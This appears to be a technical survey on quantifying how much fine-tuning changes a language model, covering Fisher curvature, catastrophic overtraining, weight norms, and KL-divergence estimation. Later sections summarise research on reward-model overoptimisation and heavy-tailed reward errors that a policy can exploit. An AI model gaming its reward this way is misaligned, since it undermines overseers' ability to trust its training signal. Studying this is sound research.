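The full Fisher matrix of a language model is too large to store. A single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 17 million entries, so its block of $F$ has about 280 trillion. *OptRot* (2025), which uses the formula to compress models, replaces these blocks with approximations that take less memory. A researcher who already has the fine-tuned model can measure its KL divergence directly, so the formula is more useful for explaining differences between models than for computing a dose.

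### When the approximation fails

The formula uses the curvature at the base model, but curvature changes as the weights move. Take a model that answers only "yes" or "no", with a single weight $w$ that sets the log-odds of "yes" to $cw$. If $p$ is the base probability of "yes", the curvature is $c^2p(1-p)$. The exact divergence is easy to compute in this case:

| Base probability of "yes" | $c$ | Curvature | Movement of $w$ | Approximate KL | Exact KL |
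|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 4 | −0.25 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

In the third row, the estimate is almost three times too high because the model soon becomes nearly certain of "yes", after which its probabilities have little room to change. In the last row, the model starts out confident, where the curvature is low, and moves to where it is high, so the estimate is too low by a factor of seven.

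Experiments on small language models have also found errors in both directions. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on pretraining text instead of by KL divergence. The same kind of formula applies, with the Hessian of that loss (its matrix of second derivatives) in place of $F$. The two matrices are equal if the model's probabilities match those of the text. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on code and found that the formula usually overestimated the loss. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and became less accurate with higher rates or longer pretraining.

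In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite error in 30-million-parameter models. They moved each model's weights along a straight line towards a version fine-tuned on news articles. The formula matched the loss close to the base model, but farther away the real loss was substantially higher than the formula predicted. The formula therefore predicts the loss well for small updates, but researchers can't assume which way it will err for large ones.

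### Longer pretraining makes models more sensitive

Springer and colleagues tested whether moving the weights by the same amount does more damage to a model that has trained for longer. They pretrained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run, so that models trained on different numbers of tokens had the same final learning rate.

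The first test added Gaussian noise to the weights. Springer and colleagues scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights before pretraining, so the noise had the same absolute size at every checkpoint. They then measured perplexity on held-out web text. For any given amount of noise, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, an effect they call progressive sensitivity.

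Longer pretraining also improved the base models. At first this improvement outweighed the extra damage from the noise, so models with more pretraining still had lower perplexity after the noise. Beyond some number of tokens, the extra damage became larger than the improvement, and perplexity after the noise began to rise. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It began at a lower token count when there was more noise.

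Fine-tuning the models on math problems, code, question answering and text classification, with learning rates from $4\times10^{-6}$ upwards, produced the same pattern. At each fixed learning rate, web-text perplexity rose more in models with more pretraining. On four of the six datasets shown, the web-text perplexity of the 30-million-parameter models still eventually got worse with more pretraining, even when the learning rate was tuned for the new task.

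In these fine-tuning experiments, Springer and colleagues use the learning rate as a proxy for how far the weights move. They don't formally justify this, but they measured the distance between the base and fine-tuned weights of the 30-million-parameter models and found that it was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the length of pretraining. This supports the proxy for checkpoints of one model size, but not across models of different widths, which can move by different amounts at the same learning rate.

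The distance was also absolute, not relative to the size of the weights. If longer pretraining made the weights larger, the same movement was a smaller relative change, and sensitivity per unit of relative change rose even more steeply than sensitivity per unit of absolute distance. If the weights shrank, the same movement was a larger relative change, which caused part of the extra damage. Reporting the norm of each checkpoint's weights would show which happened.

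The effect also appeared in a larger model. Springer and colleagues instruction-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B on the Anthropic-HH dataset and chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one, by about 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% on the ARC science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens. These checkpoints all came from one run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as token count.

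*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* did not find catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be more robust, but OLMo-7B had also seen far less text relative to its size. It had seen about 430 tokens per parameter at 3 trillion tokens, while the decline in OLMo-1B appeared above 2.5 trillion, or about 2,500 per parameter. A 7B model would need roughly 17.5 trillion tokens to reach that ratio. The 7B result can't separate the two explanations, though nobody has shown that tokens per parameter is the right scale for this effect.

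*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related instability. It made small changes to models early in fine-tuning and checked whether the runs still ended in the same region of the loss landscape. Longer pretraining could make fine-tuning less stable in both BERT-style and decoder-only language models.

### How the pretraining learning rate affects curvature

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for the cause of progressive sensitivity. They first fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates. At the same training loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on six general benchmarks, and their activations had rotated further from those of the base model.

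They trace this to the effect of step length. As a single step gets longer, the rotation increases in proportion, but the fall in loss levels off. If doubling a step's length doubles the rotation but lowers the loss by only 1.5 times as much, reaching a given loss with the longer steps takes a third more rotation in total. At the same fine-tuning learning rate, later pretraining checkpoints behaved as if the rate were higher, rotating more per step and being more likely to overshoot the lowest loss.

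To measure curvature in large models, Rofin and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ to every weight and recorded the KL divergence from the original model. The Fisher approximation shows what this captures. For independent noise, the average divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top F \varepsilon\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(F)$$

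where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the curvatures along each individual weight. This works for comparing checkpoints of one model. Between model sizes it is harder to interpret, since noise with the same $\sigma$ covers 2.8 times the distance in a model with eight times as many weights.

Curvature rose during pretraining, and the timing suggests that the learning rate was the cause. The developers of SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In both models, curvature stayed steady during the constant phase and rose sharply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. A known property of gradient descent may explain this. At a learning rate $\eta$, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and stay near it, because steps overshoot in sharper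 regions. A lower rate therefore allows higher curvature.

Rofin and colleagues' direct test did not confirm this. They continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero over the second half. Curvature changed similarly in both runs and seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the run was too short, or that switching to a different pretraining dataset disturbed it.

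Studies that pretrained models with different learning-rate schedules provide better causal evidence. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared schedules at 1 and 8 billion parameters. Models that kept a constant learning rate ended pretraining with higher loss but in flatter regions of the loss landscape. After instruction tuning, they scored 0.3 points (1B) and 1.1 points (8B) higher than the best models trained with decay. Watts and colleagues likewise found that higher peak rates and shorter decay periods reduced forgetting in 60-million-parameter models.

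Watts and colleagues also changed curvature using sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers the model towards flat regions. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with and without it, then fine-tuned both on code to the same fine-tuning loss. Pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 in the flatter model and 0.5 in the ordinary one. In the ordinary models, curvature along the fine-tuning direction increased with pretraining tokens, and sharpness-aware minimisation slowed that increase.

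The learning rate probably doesn't fully explain progressive sensitivity. Springer and colleagues decayed the rate to zero in every controlled run and still found that sensitivity increased with token count. But longer runs spend more steps at low rates, so duration and decay may work together. The path of fine-tuning also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the damage from overtraining by moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss instead of switching at once.

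### Larger weights need larger updates

Marin, an open project that builds language models, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that did well on standard benchmarks but followed instructions badly after fine-tuning with a recipe that had worked for OLMo and Llama 3. A much higher learning rate fixed many of the problems, as did repairs to the chat template. The team had also noticed that the model's weights had much larger norms than those of Llama and OLMo 2.

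Marin's *Experiment 950* tested whether the pretraining schedule had caused the large norms and whether the norms made fine-tuning harder. It trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, then fine-tuned them with the same recipe. The models finished pretraining with similar loss, but those that had spent longer at high learning rates had larger weights.

| Pretraining schedule | Peak rate | Weight norm | Average AlpacaEval score | Standard deviation |
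|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rate held for longest | $10^{-3}$ | Largest | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Cosine decay | $10^{-3}$ | Middle | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Cosine decay | $3\times10^{-4}$ | Smallest | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Marin concludes that models with larger weights need more or larger updates before their behaviour changes. The scores come from four runs per model and are all very low. The gap between the first and last rows is fairly clear, but the individual scores in the first two rows overlap. The schedules could also have affected fine-tuning in ways unrelated to norms.

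Normalisation layers give a simple reason to expect the pattern, though. They rescale their inputs, so multiplying certain weight matrices in a transformer by a constant leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Suppose two models are equivalent, but a matrix with norm 100 in the first has been scaled up to norm 200 in the second. An update of norm 1 is a 1% change in the first model and a 0.5% change in the second. Under the Fisher approximation, it produces a quarter as much KL divergence in the second model as in the first. Relative parameter change corrects for this difference in scale, but learning rate and absolute distance do not.

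High learning rates late in pretraining seem to produce both larger weights and lower curvature. But larger weights alone can lower the measured curvature if researchers use noise of a fixed absolute size, because the noise is then smaller relative to the weights. This could explain some of the apparent robustness of models pretrained at high learning rates. Researchers could find out how much by making the noise proportional to each matrix's norm.

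Weight decay in pretraining also affects fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models pretrained with more weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning. This fits Marin's account, although Han and colleagues attribute the effect to changes in the model's representations and attention matrices, and to less overfitting.

### Why a small update can still have wide effects

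Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that fine-tuning can cause side effects even when it moves the weights only a short distance. Their theorem concerns spillover, the change in a model's outputs on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. They define it as half the average squared change in output, which equals the KL divergence if the outputs are the means of normal distributions with variance 1.

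Suppose a model with two weights outputs $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and fine-tuning must raise its output on the input (1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent does this by raising $\theta_1$ by 1, which also raises the output on another input, (0.6, 0.8), by 0.6. If both inputs are ten times as large, (10, 0) and (6, 8), raising $\theta_1$ by a tenth as much, 0.1, produces the same two changes in output.

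The gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples span the fine-tuning tangent space. This space contains every direction that gradient descent can take at the start of training. When there are few examples and the weights move little, the whole update stays close to this space.

Next, take any direction of length 1 in the space and measure how much moving along it changes the outputs on other inputs, as a mean square. The smallest value over all directions in the space is $\gamma^2$, and Awasthi and colleagues call $\gamma$ the tangent-space overlap. If $\gamma$ is above zero, every direction available to fine-tuning also affects the other inputs. Their bound, with outputs at their usual scale, is

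$$\text{spillover} \geq c\left(\frac{\gamma\, r}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the model's total error on the fine-tuning examples before training, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that its outputs on those examples can change per unit of weight movement, and $c$ is a constant. To correct an error of $r$, the weights must move a distance of at least about $r/\sigma_{\max}$. Each unit of that movement changes the other outputs by at least $\gamma$. In the example with the larger inputs, $r = 1$, $\sigma_{\max} = 10$ and $\gamma = 6$, so the change is $6 \times 1/10 = 0.6$.

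A small update therefore prevents spillover only if it also learns less. Lowering the learning rate or penalising movement doesn't rotate the tangent space away from the gradients of the other inputs. The proof relies on the update being small, because its small size confines it to the tangent space.

Awasthi and colleagues used synthetic data to study linear models, two-layer networks and a model with one attention layer. They drew inputs from two groups and varied how many of six underlying directions the groups shared. They then fine-tuned each model on a few examples from one group and measured spillover on the other. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover in the linear model rose from 0.0026 when the groups shared no directions to 0.156 when they shared all six. In the attention model, it rose from 0.006 to 0.149. A penalty that kept the weights near their starting point substantially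 reduced how far they moved, but spillover stayed large when the groups overlapped heavily.

The theorem covers squared loss, while language models train on cross-entropy, and it assumes that gradient descent fits the examples completely. It also becomes weaker as the dataset grows, and real fine-tuning sets often have thousands of examples. More examples add more directions to the tangent space, and since $\gamma$ depends on the least harmful one, a single direction with no effect on other inputs brings the bound to zero. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap might explain emergent misalignment, but say that this needs testing on real language models.

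### What this means for comparing model sizes

Two models can have the same relative parameter change but different KL divergences because their curvatures differ. If the smaller model's outputs change more, that doesn't show that small models are more susceptible to fine-tuning, because the models probably also differ in pretraining length, learning-rate schedule and weight norm, any of which could be responsible.

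Pretraining length is the hardest confounder to avoid. When a developer trains every model in a family on the same number of tokens, the smaller ones get more tokens per parameter. If a higher ratio makes models more sensitive, small models will forget more at a matched weight distance even if size itself has no effect. Across generations, pretraining length can differ greatly even between models of nearly the same size. Llama-3-8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, about 7.5 times as many as the 2 trillion used for Llama-2-7B.

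Researchers can test these explanations with intermediate checkpoints. They can compare a small and a large model once at equal token counts and once at equal tokens per parameter, and see whether the gap between them changes. Watts and colleagues made the second comparison, using models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters at about 800 tokens per parameter. Checkpoints work best if they come from before the learning rate starts to fall, or if each one is trained through its own full decay, because otherwise the schedule varies along with the token count.

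Many developers release only the final model. A researcher can still report its weight norms, add random noise equal to, say, 0.1% of each matrix's norm, and measure the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. This gives an average curvature per unit of relative weight change, which can be compared across model sizes. It is only a rough guide to fine-tuning, because real updates do not point in random directions.

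## KL divergence from the base model

KL divergence compares a model's output probabilities before and after fine-tuning, so it reflects curvature as well as distance. Measuring it requires several choices, so two studies that both report "KL from the base model" may have measured different things. For a single prompt, KL divergence is defined as a sum over infinitely many possible replies. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that researchers should not expect to compute this sum exactly for neural language models, so they estimate it from samples.

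### Which direction to measure

Forward KL, KL(base || fine-tuned), averages over the base model's replies. It is large when fine-tuning removes something the base model often did. Reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's replies and is large when that model often does something the base model rarely did.

Suppose fine-tuning changes only how often a model shows its working when it answers a math question:

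| Share of replies that show working | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 0.1% | 2.76 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Rises from 0.1% to 50% | 0.69 nats | 2.76 nats |

If the share fell to exactly zero, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would still be only 0.69 nats.

*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) draws the same distinction but calls forward KL "anchored KL". It argues that the usual worry in fine-tuning is lost capabilities, which forward KL detects, rather than strange new outputs. Reverse KL is still more common in reinforcement learning because training already generates replies from the model being tuned.

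### Estimating KL from sampled replies

The simplest estimate, K1, is the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities over replies sampled from one of them. In the earlier yes/no example, where fine-tuning lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.5, reverse KL was 0.51 nats. A sampled "yes" contributes $\log(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$ and a sampled "no" contributes $\log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$. These average to 0.51, but a small sample with too many yeses would give a negative estimate, even though KL divergence is never negative.

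In 2020, John Schulman proposed an alternative now called K3. If $r$ is the base model's probability for the sampled reply divided by the fine-tuned model's, K3 averages $r - 1 - \log r$. In the example, "yes" contributes 0.21 and "no" contributes 0.81. The average is still 0.51, but no sample contributes a negative value, and the two values are closer together.

A third method uses the probabilities of all tokens at each position, not just the sampled one. It samples a reply, computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position, and adds these up. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average and never has higher variance than K1. The estimate still depends on the sampled replies, because each position's distribution depends on the text before it.

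They compared the methods on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. The table gives the average estimate of reverse KL over 512 prompts, with its standard deviation:

| Method | One reply per prompt | Ten replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| K3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact sum at each position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

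K3 did badly because the fine-tuned model occasionally generated a negative review that was far more probable under the base model, which made $r$ enormous. Amini and colleagues computed the ratio for whole replies, but reinforcement learning software usually applies K3 to one token at a time, where the ratios are less extreme.

Small KL divergences are hard to estimate precisely from samples. When two models are nearly identical, the variance of a K1 sample is about twice the KL divergence. For a true value of 0.01 nats, the standard deviation of one sample is about 0.14, so a researcher needs around 20,000 independent samples to reduce the standard error to 0.001. If the full distributions are available, computing the exact sum at each position is better.

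A method that measures KL correctly can still work poorly as a training penalty. Many reinforcement learning recipes penalise KL from the base model, with a coefficient that sets the penalty's strength. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that putting K1 directly into the loss produces a gradient that averages zero, so it does not pull the model back towards the base. Putting K3 into the loss, as the popular GRPO method does, gives a gradient that differs on average from the true reverse KL gradient. Of the four combinations they tested, only K1 in the reward gave the right gradient when training used fresh replies from the current model. Two runs with the same coefficient can therefore finish at different distances from the base model, so the coefficient does not measure dose.

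### Which prompts and whose replies

KL on the fine-tuning prompts measures how much the model changed where it was trained, while KL on unrelated prompts measures how far the change spread. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the new task. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), which selects fine-tuning data that will disturb a model less, measures it on a held-out reference set in Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Its selections had the lowest predicted drift in all five models, according to a Fisher-based estimate, but the lowest measured KL of the competing selection methods in only two, so predicting drift is no substitute for measuring it.

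The estimate depends on the replies as much as on the prompts. Forward KL requires replies from the base model, and reverse KL requires replies from the fine-tuned one. According to PyTorch's documentation for its K3 function, the result estimates neither direction if the tokens come from anywhere else. In the yes/no example, applying the reverse-KL version of K3 to the base model's answers gives 0.27 nats, although forward KL is 0.37 and reverse KL is 0.51.

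Scoring both models on human-written answers has the same problem, because it doesn't measure how they differ on the replies they would actually give. Summing over the vocabulary at each position still gives a valid comparison on that text, and it can be convenient because every model in a study is then scored on the same words.

### Nats per token and nats per reply

The KL divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over replies. A small figure per token can therefore become a large one per reply:

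| Reply length | KL per token | KL per reply | Typical probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.01 nats | 0.5 nats | 1.6 |
| 500 tokens | 0.01 nats | 5 nats | 148 |

The last column applies to forward KL. It gives the geometric mean, over replies sampled from the base model, of each reply's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the fine-tuned model. At 0.5 nats, a single reply is weak evidence of which model wrote it, while at 5 nats it is usually enough to identify the model.

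Suppose a small model writes 50-token replies and a large one writes 500-token replies. Matching them at 0.01 nats per token gives the large model ten times the KL per reply, while matching them at 0.5 nats per reply gives it a tenth of the KL per token. KL per reply suits side effects that a researcher judges from whole replies, such as whether an answer is harmful, but KL per token better describes how much a typical prediction changed. A study of model size should report both, along with the average reply length.

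Fine-tuning can also change reply length. Reverse KL uses the fine-tuned model's replies, so if those replies become twice as long, KL per reply doubles even when KL per token stays the same. Forward KL uses the base model's replies, whose length fine-tuning cannot alter. Capping reply length lowers both forward and reverse KL per reply, because it discards the divergence of every token past the cap.

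Researchers can average KL divergence over tokens in two ways. Suppose one reply has 10 tokens, another has 990, and each has a total divergence of 1 nat. Dividing the combined divergence by the combined number of tokens gives 0.002 nats per token. Averaging the two replies' per-token divergences gives about 0.05, or 25 times as much.

Tokenizers complicate comparisons between model families. If one tokenizer splits a 400-byte answer into 100 tokens and another splits it into 80, a divergence of 1 nat over the whole answer is 0.01 nats per token for the first model and 0.0125 for the second. Dividing by bytes gives 0.0025 nats per byte for both, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) warns that per-byte figures also depend on the tokenizer. Its argument is about loss per byte, which equals tokens per byte multiplied by loss per token, and the tokenizer affects both factors. KL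 per byte is likewise tokens per byte multiplied by KL per token. Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, so comparing them avoids the problem.

### Temperature and truncated vocabularies

Temperature is the number that a model's logits are divided by before they become probabilities. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens and higher ones spread it more evenly, so the KL divergence between the same two models depends on the temperature. In the yes/no example, forward KL is 0.63 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.37 at 1 and 0.13 at 2. KL divergence at a temperature of 1 compares the probabilities the models learned, but measuring the change users will notice requires the temperature they will run.

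Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. A token may then have nonzero probability under one model and zero under the other, which can make KL infinite. *Sparse but Critical* avoids this by using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed about 0.69 nats. This limit makes it stable but insensitive to differences between very large changes.

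### Why rewriting the weights has no effect

KL divergence depends only on output probabilities, so it stays the same if the weights change but the outputs don't. A researcher can also use it to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, or a model with its compressed version, without deciding which matrices to count.

KL divergence meets the other requirements for a good unit less well. Its definition doesn't include model width or depth, but the result depends on reply length and the base model's habits, both of which can vary with model size. Even K1, the simplest estimate of reverse KL, requires the fine-tuned model's replies and the probability each model assigns to them, and many commercial services don't supply those probabilities. Measuring KL on neutral prompts helps keep it separate from the side effect under study, but can miss changes that appear only on particular topics.

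### An average can hide where the change happened

Two fine-tuned models can have the same average forward KL of 0.01 nats per prompt even if one has changed by 0.01 nats on every prompt and the other has changed by 1 nat on 1% of prompts and is identical to its base on the rest.

Suppose each prompt is a yes/no question that the base model answers at random. A change of 0.01 nats moves the probability of "yes" from 50% to about 57%, and a change of 1 nat moves it to about 96%. The first model is slightly biased on every question, while the second gives the same answer almost every time on one question in a hundred. If that 1% consists of medical or security questions, the second model could be much more dangerous.

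The second model is also harder to measure. A random sample of 200 prompts has a 13% chance of containing none of the affected ones, which would lead the researcher to conclude that fine-tuning had changed nothing. With 1,000 prompts, the estimate would be 0.01 nats with a standard error of about 0.003. Reporting the median and the top few percentiles alongside the average would distinguish the two models if the sample is large enough.

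Fine-tuning can change the model's predictions much more at some tokens of a reply than at others. *Sparse but Critical* compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using the trained models' own answers to competition math problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed a much larger share of positions. On average, reinforcement learning changed the start of an answer most, so scoring only the first few tokens will give a higher average divergence than scoring complete answers.

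The few changed positions affected accuracy. When the base model generated the text but the trained model chose a small fraction of the tokens, accuracy gradually rose to the trained model's level. Replacing a similarly small fraction of the trained model's choices with the base model's removed the gains. A model's answers can therefore change substantially even when the average KL divergence per token is low.

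### The same endpoint can have different prices

KL also depends on where a model starts. Suppose fine-tuning makes two models refuse half of all requests of a certain kind. One base model already refused 10% of them and the other only 1%. If nothing else about their replies changes, the doses are:

| Refusals before | Refusals after | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.37 nats | 0.51 nats |
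| 1% | 50% | 0.64 nats | 1.61 nats |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.69 nats | 2.76 nats |

Both models end with the same behaviour, but the one that started at 1% has 1.7 times the forward KL and 3.2 times the reverse KL of the one that started at 10%. As the starting rate approaches zero, forward KL levels off at 0.69 nats, while reverse KL keeps growing.

Comparing models at the same KL has the opposite problem. At 0.37 nats of forward KL, the first model refuses 50% of requests and the second about 34%. A researcher who looked only at these final rates would call the first model more susceptible, although it started with a higher refusal rate. If small and large base models start with different rates of a behaviour, this effect can look like an effect of size. Recording each base model's rate before fine-tuning reveals the difference.

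*SoFT* (2026) suggests one possible correction. It trains models towards softened targets that lie between the base model's predictions and the demonstration answers, and divides each target's KL from the base model by the largest possible value, that of the demonstration answer itself. At one setting, the average fractions for different domains were between 41.6% and 42.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and between 48.4% and 49.9% across four groups of agent tasks for an 8-billion-parameter model. Within each model, the fractions were thus similar even across domains whose absolute changes were quite different. However, these figures describe the training targets, not the trained models, and the same setting produced a larger fraction at 8B than at 1.5B.

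### Reward overoptimisation and the square root of KL

The best-known use of KL as a measure of training strength comes from research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns to predict which replies people prefer and the language model, or policy, then trains to score well on it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL. This is because doubling a small change in the policy doubles its effect on the reward but quadruples the KL, so the square root of KL is closer to an ordinary distance.

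Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the same square root of the KL divergence to study what happens when a policy trains too hard against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a fixed 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of replies, then trained policies against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

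They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With $d$ as the square root of reverse KL from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps improving. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats.

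Most of the experiments used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, but one compared it with a 6-billion-parameter policy trained against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Measured in KL, the two policies were about equally vulnerable to overoptimisation. A plot against training steps could have made the larger policy look more resistant, because it moved a smaller KL distance in the same number of reinforcement learning steps and so would have peaked later. The comparison covers only two sizes from one family, and the researchers describe it as a brief exploration.

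Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare different training methods. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

so choosing the best of three or four replies costs about 0.5 nats, and choosing the best of 400 costs about 5. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach a similar reward. A policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, which adds KL without any benefit, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot at little cost. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. The same caution applies to comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, or supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, at equal KL.

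*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning version of the formula to methods like DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in the square root of KL fitted about as well, so the evidence for the square root is stronger than for the logarithm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect.

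*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a small KL doesn't guarantee a safe policy, because a KL penalty fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed means that extremely large errors are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. For example, raising the probability of one reply from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.013 nats of reverse KL. If the reward model mistakenly gives that reply an enormous score, the policy can get a high average reward while staying very close to the base model.

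### Does LoRA rank limit KL?

LoRA's rank restricts the directions in which the weights can move, so it might also limit how far the outputs change. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derive an upper bound on reverse KL for a network with a single layer. Ignoring terms of order $\eta^2$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} \leq \mu e^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\Vert B_0\Vert_2 \Vert\Delta A\Vert_2 + \Vert A_0\Vert_2 \Vert\Delta B\Vert_2\big)$$

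where $r$ is the rank, $k$ is the number of inputs, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting LoRA matrices, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are their changes during training. The argument first limits how much the update can change any logit, then how much that can change any log-probability. If no log-probability changes by more than $\mu$, KL cannot exceed $\mu e^\mu$.

The factor $\sqrt{r}$ is weaker evidence for an effect of rank than it looks. It enters when the proof replaces a matrix's Frobenius norm with $\sqrt{r}$ times its spectral norm. But the spectral norm alone limits how much a matrix can lengthen a vector, so this step only loosens the bound. The theorem also assumes that training uses plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and that both LoRA matrices start with random entries, whereas $B$ normally starts at zero. The researchers present the theorem as a source of intuition, not as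 a prediction for real language models.

Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters were trained with GRPO on school math problems for 300 steps, using LoRA at ranks from 4 to 128. In all three, KL rose with rank, and ranks of 64 and above gave roughly ten times the KL of ranks up to 16. Accuracy hardly changed. Full fine-tuning of the Gemma model produced at least ten times the KL of rank-16 LoRA, with or without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the fully fine-tuned model's reward fell to zero by the end of training, while the LoRA model's did not.

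Each result comes from one random seed and fixed hyperparameters, and Rottman and colleagues call their results exploratory. The choice of learning rate could skew the comparison with full fine-tuning, because LoRA generally needs a rate about ten times as high to train equally well. If both methods used the paper's standard rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, LoRA may have had a lower KL mainly because it received less training. Comparing the two at equal reward would help separate the effect of rank from that of a low learning rate.

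### A limit on lost performance

KL on the right prompts also places a limit on how much performance a model can lose. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove this for a model that learns one task and then trains on another. Let $B$ be the range of possible rewards on the old task, $H$ the maximum reply length in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ the average forward KL per token, measured on old-task prompts and replies from the model as it was before the new training. Then

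$$\text{change in average reward on the old task} \leq B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The average reward can change by at most $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two models give to any set of replies.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence per reply.
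3. The KL divergence per reply is $H$ times the average per token.

For accuracy, which ranges from 0 to 1, $B$ is 1. With an average KL of 0.01 nats per token and a maximum of 50 tokens, accuracy can fall by at most 50 percentage points. At 500 tokens, the formula allows a fall of 158 points, which is uninformative because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100. Guaranteeing a loss of 5 points or less at 500 tokens would require an average KL of 0.00001 nats per token. The bound is a worst case, and a model can change a great deal without losing any accuracy, for example by rewording its answers.

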